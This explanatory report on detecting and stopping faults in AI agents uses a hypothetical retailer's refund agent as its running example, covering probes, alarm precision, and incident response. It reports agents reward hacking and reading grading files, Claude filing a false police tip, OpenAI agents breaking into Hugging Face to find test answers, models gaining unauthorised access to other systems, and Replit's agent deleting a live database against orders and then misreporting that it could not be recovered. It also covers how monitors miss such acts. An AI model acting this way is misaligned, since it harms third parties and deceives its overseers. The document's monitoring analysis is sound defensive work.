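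As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a small program that checks these numbers for signs of a particular behaviour. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes probes for reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in how its work is scored instead of doing the task as intended.

Goodfire's researchers ran a model on simple invented code examples, some of which involved cheating. They averaged the activations for each group and subtracted one average from the other:

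d = average activations with cheating − average activations without cheating

The result, d, is a direction in the space of possible activations. A probe can score new activations by how far they lie along it.

Across three open-weight models and three benchmarks, the researchers found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of runs. They counted a run as reward hacking if the model copied a remembered solution despite instructions to solve the problem itself. They report that the probes work in real time, generalise well beyond their training data and catch cases that LLMs miss when reviewing written reasoning. Goodfire sells tools for interpreting models, so it has a commercial interest in this result. It calls review by a second language model prohibitively expensive at scale, but AI developers commonly use this method.

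A probe for cheating is unlikely to help with Fault C if the agent simply gets the return window wrong. *Structural Baselines* tested a more general method that needs no examples of faults. It records the activations just before each of the agent's actions and compares every number, h, with its average μ and standard deviation σ in successful runs:

score of a step = √(average of ((h − μ)/σ)²)

This is the z-score from the control charts, combined over thousands of numbers instead of one. Each run gets the score of its highest-scoring step. The method ranked a failed run above a successful one 79% of the time, compared with 64% for transcript length and 72% for step count. When the researchers kept only failures without any tool error, the figure dropped to 62%, and the margin of error extended almost down to chance.

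Only 64 of the 660 runs in the main test succeeded, whereas most of the retailer's cases are sound. *Structural Baselines* warns that precision stays low when failures are rare and recommends using the scores to choose runs for people to review.

A probe reads activations that the agent already computes, so it needs no extra model calls. However, it needs access to the model's internals. If the retailer rents its model from a vendor over the internet, it probably can't run a probe unless the vendor offers one.

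### Do results from planted faults apply to live agents?

The best results for profiles, sequence models and LLM reviewers come from test sets that were about half faulty, with faults that researchers created. Both choices could make the detectors look better than they would be in live use.

The balance of sound and faulty cases in the test set affects precision but not recall or the false-positive rate. At the retailer, a detector that wrongly flags 5% of sound cases would raise about 2,500 false alarms a day, even if its precision in a balanced test was 94%.

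It is harder to tell whether planted faults resemble real ones. When Dubey applied detectors to natural failures, they did no better than chance at ranking failed runs above sound ones and caught only one of three fabricated results. A trivial check for a missing final answer caught all seven runs that had stopped silently. These samples are very small, but a larger test on another project's traces also had poor results. The detector ranked failed runs above sound ones about 75% of the time, but it caught only 5% of failures at a threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms. Most of those failed runs ended within three steps of the first error, so little evidence could build up.

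Results also depend on how researchers create the faults used in testing. The AI Security Institute's *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026) reports that one LLM reviewer missed between 0.2% and 23% of harmful cases, depending on the method.

However, planted faults can be harder to locate than real ones. *DataTrace* (2026) compared 258 planted faults in data-processing systems with ten real incidents. GPT-5 located the cause of 43% of the planted faults and 70% of the real ones, and three models ranked in the same order on both sets. But the two sets had no kinds of fault in common, and almost all the real incidents were logic mistakes that produced no visible error. A test with planted faults may therefore show which model is better without showing how many real faults it will catch.

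Researchers plant faults because they lack enough labelled examples of real ones. *CatchBench* (2026) notes that no large labelled collections exist for the failures it studies, in which an agent relies on outdated or unsupported information. It plants faults in real runs and has people confirm that the altered step is wrong. It also checks whether a simple program can spot signs of editing, because a detector could score well by finding those signs instead of the fault. In *TrajAD*, people agreed with 96% of the fault labels in a sample of 500 traces. This shows that the labels were mostly right, but it does not show that real agents make the same mistakes.

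Advani acknowledges that using GPT-5 to generate the faults risks circularity, and responds with results from two outside collections. The autoencoder caught 86% of 3,802 faulty sequences from a security benchmark and 92% of 184 failures from multi-agent systems. This evidence is useful but incomplete, because neither test included fault-free sequences. A detector that flags whatever differs from its training data might have flagged those too.

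The retailer has an advantage over these researchers because its staff find real faults in their daily sample. If reviewers notice 70% of the faults in that sample, a month of reviews would yield about 300 confirmed cases of Fault C for testing a detector, but only about one case of Fault A. The retailer would therefore still have to plant examples of rare faults.

### Recording from outside the agent

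A detector can judge only what is in its records, and an agent's own trace can be incomplete. If the agent runs a script, the trace may show a single command but not the files the script opened or the websites it contacted. *AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that runs an agent in an isolated virtual machine and records its activity from outside. The system logs network traffic and system calls, which are the requests programs make to the operating system to open a file, start another program or connect to a server.

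In one test, an agent had to find invented references in a bibliography. Its trace showed one piece of code checking titles against a public database, while the outside record showed 35 connections to that database. The agent also contacted two search engines that the task had not mentioned, yet its final answer passed every test.

Bühler and colleagues looked at 88 combinations of task and model in which the agent passed every test three times. In 18% of them, at least one run included activity unrelated to the task, such as exploring other folders or contacting an irrelevant service. In 7%, all involving the same model, the agent read the files used to grade its work. They also cite a case that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026, in which an agent that already had the right data uploaded it to a public website without permission, just so it could cite a link.

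For security, the system applies fixed rules, such as an alert when a program opens a private key. The team gave an agent harmful instructions in 25 runs and left them out in another 25. The agent carried out the instructions 18 times, and the rules caught 14 of these, a recall of 78%. The rules raised no false alarms in the other 32 runs. All four misses were of one type, in which the action would do harm only later.

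Recording did not measurably slow the agent. But the speed test used ten runs with recording and ten without for each task, so it could have detected only a large effect.

The retailer's payment provider keeps its own record of every refund. If the payment tool sends a request twice after a lost connection, the agent's trace may show one $38 refund while the provider's record shows two. Comparing the two records each night would reveal the extra refund.

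### Monitoring is becoming harder

The AI Security Institute uses the term "monitorability" for how well people can tell what an AI system is doing. In *Loss of Oversight*, published in May 2026, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how monitorability might change, and warned that the foundations of oversight would probably erode without intervention. The institute then tracked properties relevant to monitorability in its pre-release tests of leading models. In December, Taylor and colleagues reported that many of these properties were weakening, some faster than they had expected.

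Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) expect the same trend in written reasoning, the text in which a model works through a task before acting. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, they studied how model design and training affect two indirect measures of how useful this text is for monitoring. They conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent, although they call both measures imperfect.

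These findings matter most for LLM reviewers that rely on an agent's stated reasoning. A rule that compares the delivery date, the policy and the payment doesn't use that reasoning, so the retailer can reduce its exposure by basing checks on its own order and payment records wherever they contain the answer.

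## Why are most alarms false, and what reduces them?

A detector can be right about 99% of sound cases and still raise mostly false alarms. The retailer's agent handles about 10,000 sound cases for every wrongful refund, so wrongly flagging 1% of them produces about 100 false alarms per wrongful refund.

### How the base rate limits precision

Let p be the base rate, r the detector's recall and f its false-positive rate. Out of N cases, the detector correctly flags N × p × r faults and wrongly flags N × (1 − p) × f sound cases. Precision is the first number divided by the sum of the two, and N cancels out:

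precision = p × r / (p × r + (1 − p) × f)

For Fault A, the five wrongful refunds a day, p is 0.0001. A detector with 90% recall would catch an average of 4.5 of the five each day.

| False-positive rate | False flags a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 500 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 50 | 8% |
| 0.009% | 4.5 | 50% |
| 0.001% | 0.5 | 90% |

For half of its alarms to be real, the detector can wrongly flag only about one in 11,000 sound cases. Improving recall helps little. At a false-positive rate of 1%, catching all five refunds would raise precision from 0.89% to 0.99%, while halving the false-positive rate would nearly double precision. The same error rates are much less of a problem for common faults. A detector that caught 90% of Fault C, the wrong return window, and wrongly flagged 1% of sound cases would have a precision of 74%.

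Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument about software that detects computer break-ins. He imagined a small network that produces a million log records a day, 20 of which come from two intrusions. A detector that caught every intrusion could wrongly flag at most one harmless record in 100,000 if two-thirds of its alarms were to be real. The anomaly detectors whose published results he reviewed had false-positive rates several orders of magnitude higher. Axelsson assumed the number of intrusions rather than measuring it, but the conclusion holds for any rare event. Erbacher (2022) writes in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* that people in the field still don't have a clear idea of how low a "low" false alarm rate has to be.

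A detector with low precision can still be useful. At a false-positive rate of 1%, staff who read all 504 flagged cases would see 4.5 wrongful refunds a day, about 90 times as many as in 500 random cases. But those reviews would use the whole daily budget of $2,000 and leave nothing for the random sample, which is how the retailer finds Fault C.

### How many measures multiply alarms

Control charts have a similar problem. A single hourly chart with limits at three standard deviations has a 0.27% chance of a false alarm in a normal hour. Suppose the retailer tracks five measures for each of 40 product categories, or 200 in total. The charts together then raise

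200 × 24 × 0.0027 ≈ 13 false alarms a day

If a real shift occurs once a month, staff will handle about 390 false alarms for each real one. When the measures are correlated, this average stays the same, but the alarms cluster. A busy afternoon may set off thirty charts at once, and the next two days may be quiet.

### False alarms in hospitals and security centres

Some of the best measurements of false alarms come from intensive care. In *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014) recorded every alarm from 77 beds for 31 days. They counted 2.56 million alarms, and the audible ones averaged 187 per bed per day. Four nurse scientists compared 12,671 heart-rhythm alarms with the recorded signals and judged 88.8% of them false. Patients could set off an alarm by brushing their teeth. Even among the 168 true alarms for ventricular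 tachycardia, a dangerous fast heart rhythm, 93% were for episodes too short to need treatment.

*Robust parameter extraction for decision support using multimodal intensive care data* describes an earlier study with similar results. Of 2,942 alarms, 86% were false, 6% were true but clinically irrelevant, and 8% were clinically relevant.

*True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) analysed 115 million computer security alerts from a US supercomputing centre. The centre's nine-person security team faced 24,000 to 134,000 alerts a day, although software handled some of them automatically from 2020. Only 0.01% of the alerts related to successful attacks.

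Far fewer than 99.99% of the alerts were mistakes. At least 27% came from real attacks that failed, and another 49% were "benign triggers", where the software correctly matched a rule but the activity had a legitimate explanation. For the retailer, a benign trigger is an anomaly that isn't a fault, like the correct $1,900 sofa refund. A customer who tries to talk the agent into a third refund and fails would count as a failed attack, and the retailer has to decide whether it wants alerts about those.

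Despite their huge number, the network alerts could not reveal four of the 11 successful attacks that Yang and colleagues matched with them. These figures come from one centre with an unusually open network, so the shares may differ elsewhere.

Some widely quoted figures for false alarms reflect practitioners' perceptions. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) surveyed 20 security practitioners and interviewed 21. The respondents confirmed that their tools raise many false alarms, but the 99% in the title is not a measured rate.

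### Where the "95% false positives" figure comes from

Publications on money laundering often say that about 95% of banks' alerts are false positives. The Stack's *Solving the billion dollar banking problem* credits "over 95%" to the journal Global Investigations Review. *Anti-Money Laundering Alert Optimization Using Machine Learning with Graphs* (2021) gives 95–98% and cites a report by Lannoo and Parlour. *Fighting Money Laundering with Statistics and Machine Learning* (Jensen and Iosifidis, 2022) says that over 98% of alarms "can be" false and cites a 2019 McKinsey article. McKinsey's *The investigator-centered approach to financial crime* (2020) gives "more than 90 percent" for most banks, in a footnote without a citation. None of these four publications gives a count of alerts to support its figure.

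The Bank Policy Institute's *Getting to Effectiveness* (2018) reports that 19 large US banks reviewed about 16 million alerts in 2017 and filed over 640,000 suspicious activity reports with the authorities. That is one report for every 25 alerts, which suggests that about 96% led to no report. The institute represents banks and considers the current rules outdated, so it has an interest in showing wasted effort.

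The count also doesn't directly measure false positives. Several alerts can lead to one report, so the share of useful alerts may be higher than 4%. But a report is only a suspicion, and at banks that kept track, law enforcement asked follow-up questions about a median of 4% of reports. A dismissed alert also doesn't prove that the customer was innocent.

False alarm rates vary widely between banks. In *Bank Secrecy Act* (2020), the GAO, the US Congress's audit office, describes a community bank where about 7,000 alerts led to 60 investigations and nine reports, or 0.1% of alerts. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) reports on a system that looks for money mules, people who move criminals' money through their own accounts. Over one month of live use, 89% of its alerts were productive, compared with 61% for the rules it was meant to improve on. Those figures don't show how many mules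 either system missed. The 95% figure is therefore plausible as a rough average for large US banks in 2017, if "false" means that no report followed, but it doesn't apply to every bank or monitoring system.

### What false alarms do to the people who answer them

People who receive many false alarms may start to ignore all of them, a problem called alert fatigue or alarm fatigue. Drew and colleagues describe a hospital patient whose monitor raised several low-heart-rate alarms before the patient's heart stopped. None of the staff on the unit that day recalled hearing them, and federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the patient's death. Yang and colleagues cite the data breach at the retailer Target, where security staff did not act on alerts that could have warned them.

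How precise alarms must be before people trust them is less clear. Axelsson drew on studies of operators in power stations, mills and ships, which suggested that most would stop trusting a device if half its alarms were false. He found no such experiments in computer security. In a later experiment, cited in *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023), Dutt and colleagues trained one group on alarms of which 52% were real threats and another on alarms of which 12% were. When both groups then judged a set with 32% real threats, the second group caught fewer of them and raised more false alarms. Reviewing a queue of mostly false alarms may therefore harm a reviewer's judgement as well as their patience.

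Yang and colleagues cite interviews with 18 members of security teams, who complained about the volume of alerts but not about false positives. Staff may tolerate a false alarm if its cause is understandable and it takes seconds to close. A reviewer who spends eight minutes on each refund would probably be less tolerant.

### When a review is worth its cost

The retailer can set its threshold by comparing the cost of a review, c, with the loss it prevents, L. If P is the chance that a flagged case is a fault, a review pays for itself when

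P × L > c

A review costs $4 and the average refund is $40. If the retailer recovers the full amount whenever a reviewer finds a fault, a review is worthwhile only if P, the chance that a flagged case has a fault, is above 10%. If reviewers miss 30% of faults, the minimum rises to 14%. The minimum also depends on the size of the refund. A $900 refund justifies a review at a 0.4% chance of a fault, whereas a $20 refund needs a 20% chance. The retailer should therefore rank flagged cases by the chance of a fault multiplied by the refund amount.

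This test applies to each case separately. Suppose a detector flags 100 average refunds and ten are faults. Reviewing them all costs $400 and recovers $400. But if ten of the cases each have a 55% chance of being faults and the other 90 each have a 5% chance, reviewing only the first ten costs $40 and recovers $220 on average. Reviewing the other 90 costs $360 and recovers only $180 on average.

Fault A fails the test at a false-positive rate of 1%, because each $4 review recovers only about 36 cents. However, if the five daily refunds have a common cause, such as a flaw in the prompt, finding one lets the retailer stop the rest. Staff would need to read about 112 flagged cases on average to find the first such refund, at a cost of $448. Fixing the flaw saves $200 a day, so the search pays for itself in less than three days. Finding the first refund through random review would cost $40,000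 on average and take 200 days to pay back.

To include this benefit, let V be the future loss that a discovery prevents:

P × (L + V) > c

If Fault A would otherwise continue for 90 days, V is $18,000 and the minimum chance drops from 10% to about 0.02%. This applies only to the first discovery, because once the retailer knows the cause, finding another case of the same fault is worth only the $40 it recovers.

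The retailer also has to pay for reviews when no such fault is present. Reading all 500 daily flags costs about $730,000 a year, which would be justified only if about 40 faults like this one occurred each year. A false-positive rate of 0.1% would reduce the flags to about 50 a day. Reading five of those at random each day would cost $7,300 a year and usually reveal Fault A within a few days, which would be worthwhile if such a fault appeared once every two years.

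### Raising the base rate

Applying the detector only where faults are likely can improve precision. If all five wrongful refunds are among the day's 1,000 repeat cases, the base rate in that group is 0.5%. The detector with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate then raises ten false flags a day instead of 500, and its precision rises from 0.9% to 31%. However, it can't find faults outside the group. If one of the five wrongful refunds were elsewhere, recall would fall from 90% to 72%.

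More specific rules also reduce false alarms. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025) examined detection rules in security centres and found that some kinds create significantly more unnecessary work. These include rules that look for a proxy instead of the harmful act itself, rules that don't distinguish successful attacks from failed ones, and rules that match a general characteristic, although people believe this last kind catches more attacks. At one centre, better-designed rules reduced the workload while maintaining coverage. For the retailer, "third refund paid on one order" would be a better rule than "customer with unusually many messages".

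### Grouping alerts and waiting before raising them

One cause often produces many alerts. In an attack that Yang and colleagues reconstructed, an intruder took over a database server and used it to probe other computers. This set off 1,100 alerts about that server, 1,069 of them for the same kind of login attempt. Software that grouped alerts by server would have shown staff one item.

Grouping keeps every alert but can hide a second fault. If 30 alerts concern the same kettle, a reviewer may open two, find ordinary returns and close the whole group, including the one wrongful third refund. Grouping also changes what precision measures. The 1,100 alerts above were all related to a real attack, so merging them into one item could lower the centre's measured precision even though staff had less to read. A fair comparison has to count incidents before and after grouping.

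Another option is to raise an alarm only if the abnormal signal persists. Drew and colleagues recommend adjustable delays for some hospital alarms, because brief spikes in a measurement often need no response. A delay also slows the response to real faults and misses any that end before the delay is over.

### Severity levels

Severity levels determine who sees an alert and how soon. The hospital monitors in the study by Drew and colleagues had four levels, from a continuous beep for a crisis to a silent text message. Only 15% of alarms made a sound. The hospital had raised several kinds of alarm, such as those for atrial fibrillation, from silent messages to audible alarms, which added to the noise.

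An alarm's level should reflect both how likely it is to be true and how serious the problem would be. *An algorithm strategy for precise patient monitoring in a connected healthcare enterprise* reports that 68.7% of the hospital's ventricular fibrillation alarms were accurate, but only 3.3% of its alarms for ventricular bradycardia, a slow rhythm, were. The retailer might interrupt someone immediately when the hourly total doubles, add third refunds to the day's queue, and only log unusual message lengths.

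Recall then depends on whether anyone reads the lowest level. *Machine Learning in Transaction Monitoring* (2022) describes a bank where software gave money-laundering alerts from some simpler detection rules a risk score from 1 to 100. In one trial, software automatically closed the lowest-scoring alerts, and a dedicated team evaluated them. In another, planners used the scores to decide which alerts to handle first. A random sample of closed alerts would let the retailer estimate how many faults this step discards.

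### A second check on flagged cases

A second check examines only what the first one flagged, so it can be slower and more expensive per case. Suppose it keeps 90% of the real faults and wrongly keeps 5% of the sound cases. Of the 504 cases flagged for Fault A each day, about four wrongful refunds and 25 sound ones remain. Precision rises from 0.9% to 14%, while overall recall falls from 90% to 81%.

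The calculation overstates precision if both checks make the same mistakes. The first check has already wrongly flagged every sound case that reaches the second, and if the second also flags 20% of them, precision is only 4%. A second check works best when it uses different evidence, such as the payment provider's record instead of the agent's trace.

*Reduction of false alarms in the intensive care unit* reports that one hospital algorithm removed 59.7% of false heart-rhythm alarms by comparing alarms with the patient's blood pressure. It removed no true alarms of most types, but it removed 9.4% of the true alarms for ventricular tachycardia. If the algorithm had removed the same share of false alarms in the study by Drew and colleagues, about three-quarters of the remaining alarms would still have been false.

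### Correcting for many tests

Widening the limits on each chart offsets the extra false alarms that come from having many charts. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the acceptable chance of a false alarm by the number of tests. The retailer's 200 charts make 4,800 tests a day. To keep the chance of any false alarm in a day below 5%, the chance on each test must be no more than about 0.001%, which requires limits of 4.4 standard deviations.

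The table shows how this affects detection times. The last column is for a CUSUM, the chart that accumulates small deviations, with its threshold set to give the same number of false alarms.

| Shewhart limits | False alarms from 200 charts | Average wait, shift of five standard deviations | Average wait, Fault B | Average wait, Fault B on a CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±3 | 13 a day | 1.0 hours | 44 hours | 10 hours |
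| ±3.7 | 1 a day | 1.1 hours | 12 days | 15 hours |
| ±4.4 | 1 in 20 days | 1.4 hours | 4 months | 21 hours |

Large shifts remain easy to detect, but Shewhart's chart becomes almost useless for Fault B, the rise of one standard deviation in hourly refund totals. The CUSUM takes only 11 hours longer to detect it. The retailer could also drop measures that nobody would act on. With five charts instead of 200, even the ±3 limits would give only one false alarm every three days, although the retailer would miss a shift that appears only in furniture refunds.

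Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published a less strict correction in 1995. It limits the false discovery rate, the average share of flags that are false. Each hour, software calculates a p-value for every measure, the chance of a score at least that extreme in a normal hour, and ranks the 200 values from smallest to largest. It finds the last one that satisfies

p-value ≤ rank × q / 200

and flags that measure and all those ranked above it. Here q is the acceptable false discovery rate. With q at 10%, a single unusual measure needs a p-value of 0.05% or less, but if 20 measures are unusual together, 1% is enough for each. The method therefore suits a bad update that disturbs many measures at once.

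It does not guarantee that 90% of a month's alarms are real. Every flag in a normal hour is false, and each normal hour has a 10% chance of at least one flag, so the retailer would have false alarms in two or three hours of every normal day.

The base rate limits this method too. Suppose the retailer applied it to a day's 50,000 refunds with q at 50%, and it flagged nine cases, about half of them wrongful. The limit for the ninth case would be 9 × 0.5 / 50,000, or 0.009%, which is the same false-positive rate that gives even odds for Fault A.

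## How long does abnormal behaviour last before anyone notices?

A correct alarm doesn't limit the harm until someone stops the agent. The time between the agent's first and last wrong actions has five parts, and the detector or the review team controls only some of them.

### Five parts of the delay

The table follows Fault B, the rise in hourly refund totals that costs the retailer $5,000 an hour. The scoring time is the CUSUM chart's average delay before an alarm, and the other times are invented.

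| Part | What has to happen | Alarm by day | Alarm at night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording | The agent's actions reach the log | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Scoring | A check examines the log and raises a flag | 10.4 hours | 10.4 hours |
| Triage | A person opens the flag | 30 minutes | 8 hours |
| Decision | That person decides to stop the agent | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| Stopping | The agent makes its last wrong refund | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
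| Total | | 12.4 hours | 19.9 hours |

Recording and scoring make up the detection delay, and the rest is response time. If the harm per hour is constant, then

expected loss = harm per hour × average total delay

Fault B therefore costs about $62,000 if the alarm comes during the day and $99,500 if it comes at night. The difference, about $37,500, is larger than the $30,000 the retailer would lose by raising the chart's threshold from 5 to 8, so the retailer might gain more from paying someone to be on call than from a more sensitive chart.

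Any of the five parts can be the slowest. If the retailer compares its refunds with the payment provider's records once a night, recording alone can take a day. Scoring can be slow because the software waits for a task to finish. LLMBase's *OpenAI Coding Agents Monitoring System Tracks Chain-of-Thought for Misalignment* (2026) reports that OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents reviewed interactions within 30 minutes of completion, so abnormal behaviour at the start of a six-hour interaction could go unreviewed for six and a half hours.

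Triage gets slower when flags arrive faster than staff can read them. If a detector flags 504 cases every day and a team reads 500 each weekday but none at weekends, the backlog grows by about 1,000 cases a week. After ten weeks, a newly flagged case waits about 20 working days if staff read the oldest flags first.

### What each fault costs while it lasts

The next table compares the retailer's three faults. Under sampled review, staff read 500 random cases a day and miss 30% of the faults in those cases. For Fault A, the five wrongful refunds a day, the detector catches 90% of faults and wrongly flags 0.1% of sound cases, and staff read all its flags the next day. For Fault B, the detector is the CUSUM chart, and its alarm comes during the day. The cost of Fault C, the wrong return window, is not obvious, so each wrong message is assumed to cost an average of $1 in late returns that the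 retailer feels obliged to accept. The delays include one day for the response, except for Fault B under the detector.

| Fault | Harm per day | Sampled review | Detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $200 | 30 days, $6,000 | 2 days, $400 |
| B | $120,000 | 16 days, $1.9 million | 12.4 hours, $62,000 |
| C | $1,500 | 2 days, $3,000 | No alarm, about $550,000 in a year |

Reviewers never flag Fault B, so the 16-day figure is based on the assumption that accountants notice it when they close the month's books, an average of 15 days after it starts. The detector's advantage on Fault A is also smaller than it appears, because reading its 55 or so daily flags costs about $220 a day whether or not there is a fault, which is more than Fault A costs.

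The simple formula understates the loss when harm grows over time. Suppose customers tell each other about a way to trick the agent, and the daily loss rises by $100 every day. After T days the total loss is

$100 × T² / 2

If the retailer always found the problem after exactly 20 days, it would lose $20,000. Random review with a constant 5% chance of discovery each day also takes 20 days on average, but the expected loss is about $40,000 because the occasional long wait is very expensive. If two methods have the same average delay, the one with the more predictable delay is therefore better.

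### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

The costliest well-documented example involves conventional trading software, not an AI agent. On 1 August 2012 the US broker Knight Capital lost control of the program that sent its orders to stock exchanges. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described the events in a 2013 order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, which Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

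| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| From 27 July | Knight installs new code in stages, but a technician misses one of eight servers |
| 1 August, 8:01 a.m. | An internal system starts to send staff emails naming an error on the router, 97 in all before trading opens |
| 9:30 a.m. | The market opens. The eighth server runs old code that keeps sending orders after it has filled them |
| Soon afterwards | Senior staff see large positions building up in one account |
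| During the incident | Staff remove the new code from the seven sound servers, which then make the same mistake |
| About 10:15 a.m. | Knight stops the orders |

Knight's router turned 212 customer orders into over 4 million trades. The company eventually lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million for each minute of the fault.

Knight's systems recorded the problem and sent the first email about it 89 minutes before the market opened. But Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived. The company's main risk monitoring tool relied entirely on people watching it. It did not display the limits they were supposed to enforce, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. The SEC also found that Knight had no procedure for when to disconnect a malfunctioning system, so its engineers looked for the cause while the system kept sending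 orders.

Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the positions built up, but had not connected it to anything that could block orders. The unwanted positions reached about $6.65 billion. If they grew at a constant rate, they passed the limit in about one second. The company knew how to build an automatic cutoff, since one of its trading groups had strategies that shut down when they exceeded their profit and loss limits.

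A repair could fail for the retailer too, because the previous version may have a problem of its own. If refunds rise after an update, it is safer to stop payments and then look for the cause than to restore that version right away.

### A false police tip that took 72 days to find

An AI agent can do damage in a single action and remain undetected for months. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes several kinds of unwanted action that the company found while testing and using its own models, including submitting a sensitive form on a real website. In that case, Claude Haiku 4.5's task was to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. It reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and filled in the tip form, stating that it might have seen someone who matched the description, although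 the page contained no description.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the police dated the tip to 11:27 p.m. on 18 July 2026. Citing TechCrunch, it says Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days later. News organisations say Anthropic told the police on 7 October, nine days after the discovery. Anthropic gives the date as 8 October and says it told them as soon as its technical review was complete.

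Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police website had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it. That, rather than any monitoring by Anthropic, is why the tip caused little harm. The police learned of it only from Anthropic, and called the delay unacceptable.

Another case from Anthropic's own testing took even longer to notice. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company searched about 141,000 transcripts of security evaluations and found three cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The search missed a set of transcripts, which Anthropic came across in August while preparing material for METR, an outside evaluator. Those transcripts contained a fourth case, from January.

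Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them (1.9%) for signs of internet access, and a Claude model reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. The transcript of the January incident had existed for about seven months, so the delay was in scoring it. If Anthropic had deleted transcripts after 90 days, it might never have found the incident.

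### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were looking for the answers to a difficult security test they were taking. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the dates.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent exchange messages and reach the internet without permission |
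| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after agents overload an internal service |
| 8 July | Agents regain access to the internet |
| 11 July | Agents run commands on Hugging Face's servers |
| 16 July | Hugging Face publicly discloses an intrusion |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual use of credentials leads OpenAI to investigate and start stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion |
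| 21 July | OpenAI publicly discloses its involvement |

OpenAI's alert came 11 days after the agents regained internet access and eight days after they entered Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face had already announced the break-in by then. The first sighting came about seven weeks earlier, but the people who handled the incident on 5 July did not know how significant it was. They repaired the overloaded service, and the tests resumed.

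OpenAI already used software to monitor its agents' written reasoning in many training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but not in these tests. When the company later ran its monitors on the records, it concluded that the current system would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

This is good evidence that missing coverage caused much of the delay, but it probably overstates how well the monitor would have performed at the time. OpenAI had used findings from the investigation to improve the monitor's recall for these kinds of behaviour. The agents also made their behaviour easier to detect by writing down their doubts, including that an attack on Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized". And an alert helps only if the recipient acts on it. In late May, a team had seen the warning signs, but the work continued.

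OpenAI now expects staff who receive one of the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If the retailer adopted this rule for night-time alarms, the total delay for Fault B would fall from 19.9 hours to about 11.4, and the loss from $99,500 to $57,000.

The retailer could easily have the same gap in coverage. If it monitors only the live version of its refund agent, it will miss real payments sent by a test copy that someone has connected to the real payment tool.

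### Damage that is complete within seconds

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, reported that Replit's coding agent had deleted the live database of an app he was building. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives, and Lemkin had told the agent to make no changes. The deletion took seconds. The agent's messages afterwards wrongly stated that the data could not be restored, but Lemkin restored it.

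The earlier formula assumes that harm continues until someone stops the agent. If the harmful activity ends by itself after a time D, the loss is

harm per hour × the smaller of D and the total delay

For a deleted database, D is a few seconds. Cutting the total delay from a day to a minute doesn't reduce the direct damage, but it lets someone restore a backup sooner and prevents a repeat. Faster detection also wouldn't reduce the direct damage from the police tip, which the agent sent in a moment.

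Replit's chief executive responded by announcing an automatic separation between development and live databases. An agent that can't reach the live database can't delete it. The retailer can't remove its agent's access to refunds, because paying them is the agent's job, so it needs controls that act while the agent is working.

### Blocking checks

When the refund agent calls the payment tool, a blocking check holds the request and compares it with the order, the policy and earlier refunds. It then allows the payment, refuses it or passes it to a member of staff. The check can stop Fault A if it looks for repeat refunds, and Fault C if it also covers outgoing messages and compares the return window in each one with the policy. It can't stop Fault B, because each refund is acceptable by itself.

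Automated checks add little delay. A rule takes a fraction of a second, and the commercial language models in Advani's test took less than a second per sequence. Having people approve every refund would be far slower. At $4 and eight minutes per case, it would cost the retailer $200,000 a day, a tenth of what the agent pays out, and require more than 800 people working eight-hour shifts.

Wrongly stopped work is the larger cost of automatic blocking. Suppose every blocked refund needs a $4 review, c, and every sound one that the check blocks also costs $6 in annoyed customers, w. If L is the loss that blocking prevents and P is the chance that a blocked case is a fault, the check pays for itself when

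P × L > c + (1 − P) × w

For an average refund of $40, the precision P must be above about 22%. A detector that flags 0.1% of sound cases has a precision of only 8% for Fault A. Blocking every case it flagged would save $180 a day but cost about $520. At a false-positive rate of 0.009%, it would save the same amount and cost about $63.

Blocking severe and irreversible actions is worthwhile even when the chance of a mistake is much lower. If mistakenly deleting a database would cost $1 million, blocking a deletion request is worthwhile even when only one such request in 100,000 is a mistake. The retailer should therefore block on weak suspicion when an action could do great damage, and let small doubtful refunds through for later review.

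Whoever designs a check also has to decide whether to list forbidden actions or permitted ones. In the Philadelphia case, Anthropic had forbidden the model to log in or open accounts, buy anything, give out personal data or send anything destructive. Bot Mutiny reports that those instructions did not rule out submitting forms. A check that allowed only reading would have stopped the tip, but also every harmless form that the test needed. Anthropic has since built tools that, in its own tests, blocked all the cases it described. That is encouraging, but it is weak evidence about the next unexpected action because the company already knew those cases.

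### Spending limits

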